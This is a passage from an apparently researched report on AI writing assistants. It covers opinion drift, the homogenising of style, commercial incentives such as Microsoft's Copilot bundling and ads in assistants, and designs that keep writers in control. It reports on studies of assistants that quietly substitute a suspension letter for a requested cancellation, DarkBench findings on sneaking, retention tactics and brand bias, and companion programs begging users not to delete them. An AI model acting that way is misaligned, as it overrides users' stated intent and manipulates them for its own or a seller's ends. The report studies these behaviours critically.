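Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran the model on real networks from Twitter, Facebook and Google Plus. The Twitter network had about 81,000 users and 1.8 million follower connections. They replaced the straight-line formula for f with curves fitted to Gemma 3 12B's edits of posts. They assigned the assistant to a random share of users instead of everyone, and drew all users' innate opinions and stubbornness at random.

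In the simulations about abortion, the average opinion became more favourable as more people used the assistant, in line with Gemma's bias. When 60% of people used it, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The shift was greatest when people were not very stubborn, opinion was almost evenly divided, and the assistant favoured the smaller side.

A high ratio doesn't necessarily mean a large shift, because it can also result from a very small one-off bias. In the simple formula, a stubbornness of 0.1 and an *m* of 0.99 give a ratio of about 8.3. If the average opinion starts at 0.40 and *ν* is 0.8, the one-off bias is only 0.004, so the final shift is about 0.03. A shift of that size could tip a close vote but would change little where opinion is lopsided.

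### Do the model's assumptions hold?

The formula assumes that an assistant edits every post. If it edited only half of them, spread evenly through the network, the average opinion in the worked example would end at about 0.48 rather than 0.53, and the majority would not change sides. The simulations include people who never use the assistant, but assume that everyone else uses it for every post.

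Actual use varies greatly between platforms. TweakTown reports that Pangram estimates AI wrote more than 40% of long posts on LinkedIn. LinkedIn also accounted for nearly two-thirds of all the AI-generated long posts that Pangram found on social media. These figures cover posts that the detector judged to be entirely AI-generated, which may not begin with a personal opinion.

People with strong opinions might also be less likely to let an assistant edit what they write. When Tsirtsis and colleagues added this to the model, the average opinion surprisingly moved further in the direction of the assistant's bias.

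Readers in the model assume that each edited post expresses exactly what its writer thinks. Real readers may be more suspicious. When LinkedIn dropped its writing features in August 2026, it added a button labelled "Seems like AI slop" (TechCentral.ie, 2026). Pressing the button removes the post from the user's feed, so the post can hardly influence her further. In the worked example, if readers discounted half of every edit, the final average would fall to about 0.48, the same as if only half the posts were edited.

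But suspicion may not be the usual response. Labeling messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive in the experiment described earlier, and readers often see no label. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) links AI writing to more engagement. If edited posts also reach more people, they would have more influence than they have in the model. But the AI may not have caused the engagement, since people who work hard to attract readers may also be keener to use AI.

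The model could also understate the effect because it assumes that editing a post doesn't change its writer's own opinion, although people who wrote with opinionated assistants did move towards the assistants' side. But it could overstate the effect, because the simulated users never reject or correct an edit, and Gemma reversed the stance of far more posts than the newer GPT-5.6 Luna did. People who used a better language model, or checked its edits, might shift less. Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large study on a real platform, which would test whether anything like the simulated shift occurs.

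### Would rival assistants cancel out?

If people use assistants with different leanings, the biases could offset each other. Suppose half the people in the worked example use an assistant with a neutral point of 0.8 and the other half use one with a neutral point of 0.2. The average post then moves towards 0.5, and the average opinion ends at about 0.43 instead of 0.53.

A choice of assistants limits convergence only if the assistants differ. Tsirtsis and colleagues found broadly similar biases in models from different companies, perhaps because the companies trained them on much of the same internet text. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, 2025) attributes convergence partly to models reproducing patterns in their training data and partly to people relying on the same models. Having a choice makes people less reliant on one model,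 but does little about patterns that all the models have learned.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested many models on 100 open-ended requests and found that different models often gave strikingly similar answers, sometimes with long passages in common.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes how much this shows. The original study compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to differ more. The reanalysis looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and 20% to 32% of them still exceeded the similarity score that the original study had treated as a sign of convergence. Ordinary pairs of answers to the same request exceeded it two to three times as often, so some of the similarity remains unexplained. Changing the prompt also reliably produced more varied answers. The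 reanalysis leaves open whether the "hivemind" is real, but it gives good reason to think that the original study overstated it.

### Personalised assistants

In Thejaswi and colleagues' model, if everyone moves 30% of the way towards one shared style, the distance between any two writers' styles shrinks by 30%. Retraining the shared assistant on its users' writing changes the shared style but not this distance. An assistant that learns each writer's habits could preserve more variety than a shared one.

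Suppose instead that each writer has her own assistant, which learns partly from her and partly from everyone. If a share *ρ* of what it learns comes from her own writing, and she moves a fraction *k* of the way towards it, the remaining distance is

(1 − *k*) / (1 − *ρk*)

When *k* is 0.3 and *ρ* is two-thirds, writers keep 87.5% of the original distance between them. They keep all of it if each assistant learns only from its own user.

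Thejaswi and colleagues apply this model to style, not to opinions. A personalised assistant could imitate each resident's style when they answer a council survey and still suggest more cycle lanes to all of them. Their answers would sound different but make the same request, and the council might mistake them for independent support. Personalisation could also extend to opinions, since Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that models leaned towards the politics mentioned in a user's biography. That would preserve the differences between liberals' and conservatives' opinions, but might make opinions within each group more alike.

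### Earlier technologies that standardised writing

People have accepted a lot of uniformity in writing before. Printing and dictionaries helped give English a mostly settled spelling, and spellcheckers now enforce it in millions of documents. This spares readers from puzzling over unfamiliar spellings. In Thejaswi and colleagues' terms, few writers attach much value to a distinctive spelling of "receive", so little is lost when everyone spells it the same way.

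This is a good argument against treating every loss of variety as harm, but it applies best to corrections of spelling and grammar. It is less convincing when an assistant supplies a story's plot or a festival's typical activities, as in Agarwal and colleagues' study of Indian and American writers. Standard spelling makes a description of food easier to read without replacing details such as nutmeg and date chutney with a general phrase like "rich flavors and spices".

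A fair comparison should also include people who would not have written without help. If an assistant makes 1,000 letters to a council more alike but encourages another 200 residents to write, the council may hear about problems nobody had mentioned before. The metaphor experiment hints that assistance could add variety in this way. Its most varied metaphors came from people who wrote in a second language but used the AI in their native one, although the researchers call the evidence for that advantage only suggestive.

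## Do commercial incentives shape what assistants suggest?

Most of the leanings described so far could arise by accident, from a skewed corpus or a badly worded instruction. Some critics suspect that companies also shape an assistant's suggestions to make money. That suspicion combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

- **Gain:** the company earns more if its product or its users behave in a certain way. Prices and accounts can show this.
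- **Design:** the company built or presented the product as it did in order to get that gain. Proving this usually takes internal documents, testimony or a design that is hard to explain otherwise.
- **Text:** the assistant suggests different words as a result. To show this, somebody has to compare its suggestions with and without the commercial influence.

Hotmail, a free email service launched in 1996, satisfied all three. It needed users, so at an investor's urging its founders added a line advertising free email accounts to the end of every outgoing message. This plainly changed what people sent. A language model could do something similar far less visibly, by making some phrases slightly more likely than others.

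Companies that make writing assistants have several possible incentives. The last column of the table is conjecture about what each might do to a draft:

| Incentive | What benefits the company | Possible effect on a draft |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | People keep paying | Text that satisfies the writer, whether or not it serves her purpose |
| Bundling | People pay for the assistant along with software they already need | Suggestions reach people who never chose to have them |
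| Usage targets | People accept more suggestions | Safe, common phrases that few people reject |
| Data | The assistant can read more of people's emails and files | Suggestions that draw on private material |
| Advertising | People notice or buy a sponsor's product | Suggestions that name or praise the product |

Usage targets could affect what people write even if nobody intends to mislead them, because people tend to accept the likeliest phrases most often, as they did with "roads" in the council survey example.

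### Microsoft's Copilot plans

In October 2024, Microsoft added Copilot to its Australian Microsoft 365 Personal and Family plans, which include Word and Outlook. It also raised the annual price of the Personal plan from A$109 to A$159 and the Family plan from A$139 to A$179. A year later, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft.

The ACCC alleges that Microsoft used two emails and a blog post to mislead roughly 2.7 million subscribers into thinking they had to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. They could also move to a "Classic" plan, which kept their existing features at the old price without Copilot, but they would learn of it only if they selected "Cancel subscription" and continued to the next page. The ACCC alleges that Microsoft deliberately concealed this plan to get more people onto the more expensive plans.

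Microsoft (2025) apologised that November, admitted that it "could have been clearer", and offered refunds to eligible subscribers who switched to Classic by the end of the year. But it has contested the case. The Australian law firm Maddocks sets out Microsoft's defence in *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices* (2026). Microsoft accepts that the emails and the blog post did not mention the Classic plan. It argues that people who subscribe to software expect new features, and that Classic was a "retention offer", a temporary product for customers about to leave. It also points to a support article and another blog post from January 2025 that did mention the plan.

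Maddocks doubts these arguments will succeed, because a customer who receives a message about her choices would expect it to mention a cheaper option. The court had not ruled when the firm published its analysis in July 2026.

Regulators in Europe have since raised similar concerns. The Italian Competition Authority (2026) opened an investigation in June, saying that Microsoft seemed to have moved customers to a more expensive plan unless they withdrew. Calatayud (2026) reported in *Microsoft Probed in Italy Over Pricing of AI Bundles* that Microsoft said it would cooperate and was committed to complying with Italian consumer law. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began its own investigation on 27 July. The CMA says on its *Microsoft* (2026) case page that it has made no finding and will give an update by the end of the year.

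If all 2.7 million Australians had renewed at the new annual prices, Microsoft would have collected at least A$108 million a year more than before. The company also had reason to want more people to use Copilot. It had added the assistant to one product after another, but only a small fraction of users were paying for it, according to The Next Web's *Italy opens an antitrust probe into Microsoft 365's AI price rise*.

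The ACCC's allegation about design concerns how Microsoft sold the plans, not how it built the model, and the case contains no evidence about the text Copilot suggests. Even if Microsoft misled a subscriber into paying for Copilot, the assistant could still have given her faithful suggestions.

Bundling can also replace one writing tool with another. Word used to offer rewrites when users right-clicked on a selected sentence. Microsoft (2025) told customers that it would stop supporting this preview feature after 1 October 2025 and encouraged them to use Copilot instead. That moved people who wanted rewrites towards the product Microsoft was trying to sell. But Microsoft also gave an ordinary product reason in the notice, which was that Copilot can take account of context and revise a passage repeatedly. The notice alone doesn't show whether the commercial reason or the product reason mattered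 more.

### Gemini's access to Gmail

An assistant that can read someone's email may make better suggestions. The same information could be valuable to a company that sells advertising, so the choice of privacy settings can also be a commercial decision.

In 2025, two Google users filed a proposed class action over such a setting, alleging that Google had once asked people to opt in to Gemini but later turned it on by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet. One of them, Thomas Thele, says he did not turn on the "Smart features" setting and nobody told him about the change, according to the National Law Review.

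Google denied wrongdoing and argued that the users had not alleged "that any specific communication of theirs was ever accessed" (Reuters, *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims*, 2026). Judge Noel Wise dismissed the case on 7 July 2026 but allowed the users to amend it. According to Wen, a lawyer at a firm that defends companies against such claims, the complaint listed sensitive information that Gemini could have read but did not identify anything it had read or used. The users could also remove any future risk by turning the feature off.

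MLex's *Gmail users files amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026) reports that Gmail users filed an amended complaint in August. The complaint accuses Google of enabling Gemini by default while presenting it as opt-in.

If the allegation is true, Google made a design decision that gave its model access to more data, since most people don't change default settings. It would still be unclear whether Google did this to earn money or because it thought people would like the features but never find the setting.

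The judge noted that the users had not seen their data affect "targeted advertisements, personalized suggestions, or other changes in their services". Her ruling means that they had not described a concrete harm, but it doesn't establish that Gemini didn't use their emails. An ordinary user would find it hard to describe such a harm, because Gmail doesn't show which emails influenced a suggestion.

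### Advertising in assistants

Advertising is the incentive most likely to affect wording directly, because a sponsor may want particular words to appear.

In November 2024, the AI search company Perplexity began testing sponsored follow-up questions, which were paid suggestions shown among the questions a user could click on after reading an answer. Perplexity labelled these questions and said that advertisers would not write or edit the answers. However, users were putting these questions to a search engine rather than writing to another person.

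OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT for American adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. It said it would label the ads, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT wrote. The following month, Anthropic said that Claude would carry no ads and that advertisers would not influence its responses.

OpenAI stands to gain from its plan to sell advertising, and a space for ads helps it do so, but neither shows that ChatGPT drafts a different email when an advertiser has an interest in the subject. Outsiders could test this by sending thousands of identical requests, such as "write an invitation to a coffee morning", from accounts with and without ads, and counting the brands in the results. Both types of account would need to use the same model, because a difference between the free and paid models could otherwise be mistaken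 for advertisers' influence.

### When a sponsored suggestion would pay

A calculation with invented numbers shows why it matters whether users notice. When someone types "Shall we meet for coffee at", the program can suggest "the station café", which 30% of writers would accept, or the name of a coffee chain, which 20% would accept. The company values each accepted suggestion at one unit, and the chain pays it one more unit whenever a writer accepts the chain's name.

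For every 100 writers, the café is worth 30 units to the company and the chain is worth 40, although fewer people want it. But some writers may notice the sponsorship and use the product less. Let *p*₀ be the acceptance rate of the ordinary suggestion, *p*ₛ that of the sponsored one, *b* the sponsor's payment, *q* the share of writers who notice and *k* the cost of each one who does. The sponsored suggestion pays if

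*p*ₛ(1 + *b*) − *qk* > *p*₀

If each writer who notices costs the company two units, the company makes money as long as fewer than 5% notice. Labelling the suggestion would raise that share to nearly 100%, but each writer who notices might then cost the company much less, because people resent an open advertisement less than a hidden one.

In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Brian Jay Tang and colleagues tested whether people notice ads woven into a chatbot's answers. They had 179 people use a chatbot with no ads, unlabelled ads, or labelled ads. Participants had trouble detecting the ads and rated the answers with unlabelled ads more highly. Once they learned about the ads, they found them manipulative and intrusive.

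The experiment suggests that *q* can be low and *k* high in the calculation, so a company could profit from hidden ads until somebody exposed them. But the ads appeared in a chatbot's answers, where people are used to seeing products recommended. A writer might be more alert to a brand name in a message she is about to send under her own name, or less alert if the suggestion is only two words long and she is in a hurry.

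### A letter that suspended instead of cancelling

An assistant can also serve a seller's interests without mentioning any product. For example, if someone asks for a letter cancelling her gym membership and the assistant writes one asking to pause it for three months instead, the gym keeps a customer it would have lost.

Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, tested whether people would send a letter altered in this way. In an experiment with 360 participants, some had an assistant that wrote a suspension letter when told to write a cancellation letter. Of these participants, 75% sent it, including 11 who said at the end that they wanted to cancel. The others who sent it may have come to think that suspension was good enough, perhaps because the letter introduced the idea.

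Other participants had an assistant that openly resisted the instruction. Fewer of them completed the task, but the letters they sent carried out the instruction. Substitution was less of a nuisance than open resistance, but more likely to produce a letter that did something else.

This experiment used a writing task, so it is more relevant than most research on commercial manipulation, but the assistant had no commercial motive. It departed from the instruction because of what it had inferred about the user from earlier exchanges. Yang also tested how six models handled such a conflict, using controlled conversation histories. Some resisted, while others changed what they produced. The results show that writers can miss the kind of alteration that would suit a seller, but not that any seller has arranged one.

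### DarkBench and tactics that keep people talking

Designers use the term "dark patterns" for interfaces that lead people into choices they did not intend, such as a cancellation button that is hard to find. *DarkBench* (2025), by Esben Kran and colleagues, applies the idea to what language models write. It consists of 660 prompts in six categories, three of which bear most closely on commercial influence:

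- **Brand bias:** the model favours its own developer's products, for example when a user asks it to compare chatbots.
- **User retention:** the model encourages a feeling of friendship that could keep the user coming back.
- **Sneaking:** the model changes the meaning of a user's text when asked to rephrase or summarise it.

The other categories are flattery, claims to human qualities and harmful content. Kran and colleagues ran the prompts on 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral, and had other language models judge the responses. The judges flagged 79% of the relevant conversations for sneaking. Retention tactics were most common in Meta's Llama 3 70B, at 97%. These models are at least two years old, so the rates are weak evidence about current products.

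Brand bias and retention are mainly problems of chat, since a model has few opportunities to befriend its user while completing a phrase like "Thank you for your". Sneaking is the category that involves writing, and its high rate fits the evidence that models alter essays they have been asked only to correct. But the category covers changes of meaning whether or not anyone profits from them. It would include a model turning a student's doubts about self-driving cars into enthusiasm without payment from a car company.

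Responses alone can't establish whether developers explicitly designed a model to favour their own products, although Kran and colleagues concluded that this was true of some models. A model might praise its maker because it was instructed to, or because its training text included a lot of the maker's publicity. The audit of Grok traced a leaning to one guideline, which was possible only because X had published the feature's instructions.

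Users' own reports have similar limits. Yang also collected 118 public accounts of assistants and AI companions causing such problems. In some, companion programs begged users not to delete them or invoked shared memories when people tried to leave. Yang notes that incentives to retain users may have contributed, but the accounts contain no evidence about why the programs behaved this way. They are also a selection of complaints, so they can't show how common such behaviour is. Yang cites other research finding that emotional appeals when users say goodbye can prolong conversations with companions, and that people mistake some manipulative behaviour for ordinary help.

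### LinkedIn and the argument from competition

None of these cases or experiments shows a deployed writing assistant tilting its suggestions for profit. Companies also have commercial reasons not to do it. Someone who pays A$159 a year for help with her letters wants them to express what she means. A law firm would quickly drop an assistant that inserted brand names into its contracts. The basic product is also easy to copy, and a writer who distrusts one chatbot can paste her draft into another within a minute.

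The recent history of LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, partly supports this argument. A social network benefits when people post more, because posts give members something to read and advertisers somewhere to appear. According to TechCentral.ie's *LinkedIn regrets its own AI tools* (2026), LinkedIn's spending on AI helped its subscription and advertising revenue grow, but its writing tools also led to many poor posts.

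Members had shown their reluctance well before that. NPR's *LinkedIn is rolling back its AI prompt questions* (2024) reported that the company had quietly withdrawn some of the AI prompts that paying members kept seeing in their feeds. In 2025, Ryan Roslansky, then LinkedIn's chief executive, said of the tool for polishing posts, "It's not as popular as I thought it would be." According to Entrepreneur, he thought members feared their professional reputations would suffer if others noticed that AI had written their posts.

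In July 2026, LinkedIn announced that it would remove its "enhance your post" tool. The replacement would proofread posts without changing the writer's voice, according to *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The new "seems like AI slop" button attracted a million people within weeks, Fortune (2026) reported. The proofreader followed in September. *LinkedIn ditches post enhancement, launches Post Proofreader* (Hutchinson, 2026) linked the change to a growing backlash against AI-generated posts.

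LinkedIn stood to gain from more posts, yet it gave up a tool that helped people write them and chose one that interferes less with their text. That is roughly what the argument from competition predicts. But readers could see their feeds filling with similar, inflated posts, whereas they could not have seen a slight shift in the opinions those posts expressed. Tsirtsis and colleagues found such shifts when they gave other models a similar task, but they did not test LinkedIn's tool, and their results give no evidence of a profit motive.

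Companies lose customers to competitors only over problems those customers notice, and the customer is not always the writer. An employer may choose the assistant its staff use, and may be happy with one that makes their emails more cautious than the staff would like. On a free plan with advertising, the advertisers are the paying customers.

Customers must also be able to leave. Gina Cass-Gottlieb, who chairs the ACCC, argues that many people would not lightly cancel Microsoft 365, because its programs are essential to them and the bundle has few substitutes. Business customers may be in a similar position. The CMA is investigating whether Microsoft has enough power in business software to justify special regulation, and must decide by February 2027. According to the law firm Macfarlanes, the investigation covers Word, Outlook and the Copilot features inside them.

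## When do writers stay in control?

An assistant's leanings, whatever their source, matter less if people can use it without following them. People who see assistants as ordinary tools can point to experiments in which the same software gave different results depending on what its users wanted.

A writer can be "in control" in two senses. She may feel in control, which researchers learn by asking her. Researchers can also measure whether she is independent, meaning that her text and decisions depend little on what the assistant happened to suggest. Some writers felt in control of inline suggestions even though their essays followed the assistant's topics, so feeling in control doesn't guarantee independence.

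### A bonus for originality

In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) tested whether writers' goals change how an AI assistant affects their text. In the first trial, 200 people planned a short story for up to five minutes without AI and then wrote it. In the second, 400 people wrote a pitch of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera. In each trial, the researchers randomly gave half the participants a chat assistant running OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, to use however they liked. They also promised half the participants a bonus for originality, which only the most original entries would win, and the other half a bonus for reaching a set standard of technical quality.

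Most people who had the assistant asked it for at least one complete draft (91% of the story writers and 83% of the pitch writers). These drafts were very similar, and many of the stories began with "I woke up". But people rarely submitted them unchanged. As measured by embeddings, the first drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another than the final texts. Even so, in 19 of 28 comparisons, the final texts were significantly more alike than those of people who wrote alone.

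The originality bonus narrowed this gap. Among people with the assistant, it made the camera pitches more varied on six of seven measures. The results for stories were mostly in the same direction but were not statistically significant. In the typical pitch, 67% of the three-word sequences came from the AI when the bonus was for originality, compared with 87% when it was for quality. People aiming for originality put about as much effort into their prompts as the others, so much of the extra variety probably came from their own editing.

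The researchers assigned the bonuses at random, so this is good evidence that an assistant's effect depends partly on its user's goal. But the two bonuses also differed in that only one involved competition. The texts written for originality scored slightly lower for technical quality and were still less varied than texts written without AI.

In the story trial, people who copied little from the AI wrote stories that were about as varied as those written without it. Light users in the essay experiment on money and happiness also kept their own voice. In both studies, however, people chose how much to use the assistant, and those who used it sparingly may already have had more ideas of their own. Experience didn't seem to help people stay independent, since those who had used AI more tended to copy more. Many people who copied heavily still said they were in charge of the text.

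### A game that forbids the suggested word

Inline suggestions leave less room for this kind of deliberate use because they appear mid-sentence. *Nonslop* (Edwards and Togelius, 2026) studies when people decline them, using a browser game in which players answer short prompts, such as a request to describe the sky, while a small language model suggests the next word. Players break the rules if they use that word. Easy mode marks each violation with screen effects and a tally, and hard mode also blocks the word.

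The 74 players made no attempt to use a suggested word in 73.8% of their 214 answers. Attempts were most common when the prompt asked for an explanation, at 0.79 per answer, compared with 0.22 for personal prompts and 0.12 for creative ones. Players may have wanted more help with questions that seemed to have a correct answer. But some counted attempts may have been coincidences, where a player happened to type a suggested word, and explanations may use more predictable words than descriptions of an imaginary holiday.

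Edwards and Togelius suggest that people may accept so many AI suggestions in commercial products because of the interface, not because they want them. Their game can't show this, because it penalised acceptance and had no version that left players free to choose. The sample was also unusual, since more than half of the 303 people who tried to load the game could not.

The game does show that people can refuse suggestions when they have a reason to pay attention. But the suggestions they refused sometimes still changed what they wrote. In a survey of seven players, some said that when the game suggested a word they might have used anyway, they picked a synonym or restructured the sentence.

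### Planning, drafting, reviewing or revising

When a person contributes may matter more than how much. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divided story writing into six steps: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. A different person or a fresh copy of GPT-4 Turbo did each step, working from the result of the previous one. The study covered 427 versions of stories, and 333 people contributed.

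Independent raters found the stories written entirely by AI more creative than those written entirely by people, at 5.10 against 4.35 on a seven-point scale. But the human stories were much more varied. The researchers measured diversity as one minus a story's average similarity to others written from the same prompt, and it averaged 0.53 for the human stories and 0.19 for the AI ones. They then gave people a single role and left everything else to the AI:

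| The human role | Diversity of the final stories |
|---|---|
| Planning | 0.36 |
| Writing the first draft | 0.28 |
| Reviewing | 0.21 |
| Revising | 0.40 |

Stories with a human plan and stories with a human draft were about equally varied at first, but the AI's revisions removed more of the variety from those with a human draft. The AI mostly reworded and elaborated on what it received, so an idea in the plan could survive even when the sentences changed. Human revisers worked last, so the AI could not undo their changes. Their stories had the lowest average creativity rating of the four groups (4.54), but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

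Human reviewers could only comment, and the AI mostly did not follow their advice. Their stories were no more varied than those written entirely by AI. Yet the reviewers rated their own creative contribution about as highly as the planners, drafters and revisers rated theirs. People who guide an assistant through comments may therefore overestimate their influence on the result.

Unlike these participants, someone writing her own letter can plan it, read the AI's version and restore whatever is missing. Current assistants also use much newer models than GPT-4 Turbo, and these models may follow comments better.

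### What people gain from assistance

Independence is only one thing a writer may want. An assistant can also help her say something she could not otherwise have put into words, or could have expressed only with another person's help.

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers produced more papers after they began using language models. For researchers with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, the increase was between 23.7% and 46.2%, depending on the collection of papers. It was larger for researchers likely to find writing in English harder. Names are a crude guide to someone's first language. Scientists may also start using AI just when they have more to publish, so the models may not have caused all of the increase.

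*LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) found a related pattern in biomedical papers, where a larger share of the AI-assisted ones had first authors based outside the English-speaking world. It warns that researchers have unequal access to good assistants, so the technology could create new advantages while reducing old ones. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) adds that assistants may help these researchers meet the norms of scientific English while reinforcing those norms as a test of good science. A researcher could gain readers but lose some of what made her prose distinctive, as the Indian essays lost some of their detail.

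People with dyslexia may need help with more than spelling. *LaMPost* (2022), which describes a prototype email assistant for adults with dyslexia, notes that they can find it hard to order their ideas, match a tone and write precisely. Many dictate their ideas, copy templates or ask friends and family to check their drafts, all of which can take extra time. An assistant might let them rely less on other people, even if they rely more on software. The paper is good evidence of the need for help, but weaker evidence about current products, which run on far more capable models.

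*Harnessing AI for aphasia* reports on one patient with aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke. When the patient wrote with ChatGPT, the only errors were two awkward phrases. The patient found ChatGPT useful for finding words and combining ideas, but sometimes complained that its sentences were long and complicated. Asking it to edit existing text worked better. A single case can't show how often other patients would benefit.

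Less skilled writers also tend to gain more than skilled ones. In the earlier experiments, paragraph suggestions most helped people who didn't write regularly, and AI story ideas most helped the less creative writers. These gains may not last without the AI. *Rethinking AI-assisted writing instruction* cites studies in which some students who had used ChatGPT overestimated their writing ability or struggled to perform as well without it. A student interviewed for *Co-Writing with AI* (2026) worried that using AI even for minor edits would erode the patience needed to perfect a sentence. Teaching may help. *From tool to scaffold*, a study of Saudi students learning English, cites reviews that found the strongest benefits where teachers had students revise in stages and showed them how to judge and adapt AI suggestions.

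An assistant can also widen a writer's choices by asking questions. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) compared people's first ideas with the versions they refined using three kinds of assistant. Ideas became more varied when the assistant asked questions (by 0.07 on the study's scale) and less varied when it made suggestions (by 0.03) or took the lead (by 0.09). This analysis was exploratory and concerned ideas, not finished texts. But a similar assistant could ask the tenant what she will do if her landlord doesn't reply, which might prompt her to set a deadline.

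### Six ways to keep the writer in charge

Designers have proposed several ways to reduce an assistant's influence while keeping its benefits. The table separates what is known about how writers feel from what is known about what they write and decide.

| Remedy | Feeling of control or ownership | Text and decisions | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions only on request | No clear comparison | No clear comparison | The writer has to know when and what to ask |
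| Two assistants with different roles | Not measured directly | Ideas about as varied as without AI | More writers felt overwhelmed |
| Writing a draft first | Stronger, according to users | Mixed results | The writer does most of the work |
| Approving each change | Not compared | Little gain unless writers gave reasons | Giving reasons more than doubled decision time |
| Suggestions in the writer's own voice | Stronger | More AI text | The writer hands over a sample of her writing |
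| A display of similarity to AI text | Four users became more aware | Not tested | The writer must record the AI text she consults |

### Suggestions on request

If suggestions appear only when the writer asks, they can't interrupt her before she knows what she wants to say. *Who Owns the Text?* used this design with 176 people. Each wrote an email without AI, and a proposal and a cover letter with an assistant that made suggestions only at the press of a button. They still felt less ownership of the assisted texts, by about 1.0 point for the proposal and 0.85 for the cover letter on a seven-point scale. They also found the assisted writing easier, by about 0.9 points.

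Writers evidently can press a button and still not feel that the text is their own. But the study had no group with automatic suggestions, so we can't tell whether those would have been worse. The type of text may also have affected the ratings.

*Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026) compared automatic suggestions with ones users requested. The researchers expected automatic suggestions to reduce users' sense of ownership but found no drop. This was a weak test, because users often couldn't tell the two kinds apart. The paper suggests that people may find it easier to discard a suggestion they made no effort to request, and that automatic suggestions can raise ideas they wouldn't have thought to ask for.

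### Two assistants instead of one

*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) tested whether differing advice preserves variety. People wrote a short argumentative essay and a short creative one, either alone, with one general assistant, or with two assistants that had different roles, one running on Claude and the other on ChatGPT. For the argumentative essay, one of the pair raised counterarguments while the other looked at logic and evidence. The assistants mainly commented on the writing and did not complete it. The researchers analyzed data from 247 of the 419 people recruited, excluding those who failed an attention check or wrote too little.

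One AI assistant improved the essays by 0.33 points on a five-point scale, and two improved them by 0.23. The similarity of ideas between writers was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. So one assistant made people's ideas slightly more alike, while two made almost no difference. But the difference in similarity between one assistant and two was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.065). It's also unclear whether the second model or the division of roles mattered, because the researchers introduced both together.

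People with two assistants were the most likely to feel overwhelmed or confused, and they found the help less useful than people with one assistant did. One participant said that messages popping up from ChatGPT and then Claude made it harder to focus. Longer lists of inline suggestions had a similar drawback.

### Writing the draft first

*PeerPen* (2026) describes an assistant for people who offer mental health support to their peers online. Users felt the strongest ownership when they wrote a reply themselves and the AI then improved it. One user who had started from an AI draft felt they were mostly editing the AI's work.

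The evidence on the texts themselves is less consistent. Röttger and colleagues found smaller changes when the AI had a full paragraph to work from. They also found that it made political opinions seem more extreme, and that this effect was strongest when writers supplied only bullet points. But Li and colleagues found that AI revision removed much of the variety that human drafts had introduced.

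A writer who drafts first can compare the AI's version with her own, but the draft protects her meaning only if she makes the comparison. Drafting also takes up much of the time the assistant could have saved her.

### Approving each change

Tracked changes make it easier for writers to compare proposed edits with the original text. *Beyond the Chat* (2023) describes InkSync, an editor that underlines each proposed edit in a colour showing which part of the system suggested it. The writer then accepts or dismisses the edits one at a time.

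In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested whether deciding on suggestions one by one makes people more careful. University students wrote a proposal for a data analysis and then received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1. Four were sound, and the researchers had designed the other four to be flawed, for example by citing invented references. All the students saw a note that AI content can include mistakes. The researchers randomly assigned 65 students to accept or reject each suggestion, and 64 to also write a reason for each decision.

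Students who only made the decisions accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions (an average of 2.6 out of four), while those who also gave reasons accepted 41% (about 1.6). But the students who gave reasons accepted 86% of the sound suggestions, compared with 81% in the other group, so they weren't simply rejecting more suggestions of every kind.

Deciding on each suggestion separately seemed to make little difference unless students also gave reasons. About 31% of the students who decided one by one without giving reasons accepted all eight suggestions, compared with 32% of a third group who could accept everything with a single choice. Among students who gave reasons, 16% accepted all eight.

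Writing the reasons took time. Among students who rejected at least one suggestion, the median time for all eight decisions was 297 seconds with reasons and 121 without, a difference of about 22 seconds per suggestion. That may be worthwhile for a research proposal but not for an email about moving a meeting. Some students also put in little effort, and a few gave the reason "Not really necessary" for every flawed suggestion.

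The experiment measured whether students could spot mistakes, which is easier than spotting a slant. An invented reference is wrong whoever uses it. But "at your earliest convenience" contains no error, and the tenant could write a sensible reason for accepting it. Warnings about bias failed in the experiments on opinions, and nobody has shown that written reasons would work better there.

### Suggestions in the writer's own voice

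*Who Owns the Text?* also tested personalised suggestions. For half the participants, GPT-4o identified five features of their style from a sample of their earlier writing and used them to shape its suggestions. This raised their sense of ownership by about 0.43 points, although it remained below the level for unassisted writing. Personalisation also increased the share of AI text, so participants felt more ownership even though they had contributed less of the wording. Measuring only ownership would miss that smaller contribution.

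Personalisation made no meaningful difference to how hard people found the task, but it requires them to share their writing, which may be private.

Simply telling a model to keep the writer's voice can backfire. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) gives the example of a writer who noticed that a stranger online had changed their display name to "disgusting trash". In the original, the writer says plainly that they became worried. Claude, told to preserve the writer's voice, changed this to "Something inside me shifted", apparently treating the voice as something to heighten.

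### A display of borrowed text

Writers might resist an assistant's influence better if they could see it. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) began by measuring how closely people's answers resembled AI text they had seen. Their 47 participants read an O. Henry short story and completed an analytical task and a creative one, with AI help on one of them. The help was a complete answer for the analytical task and an outline for the creative one.

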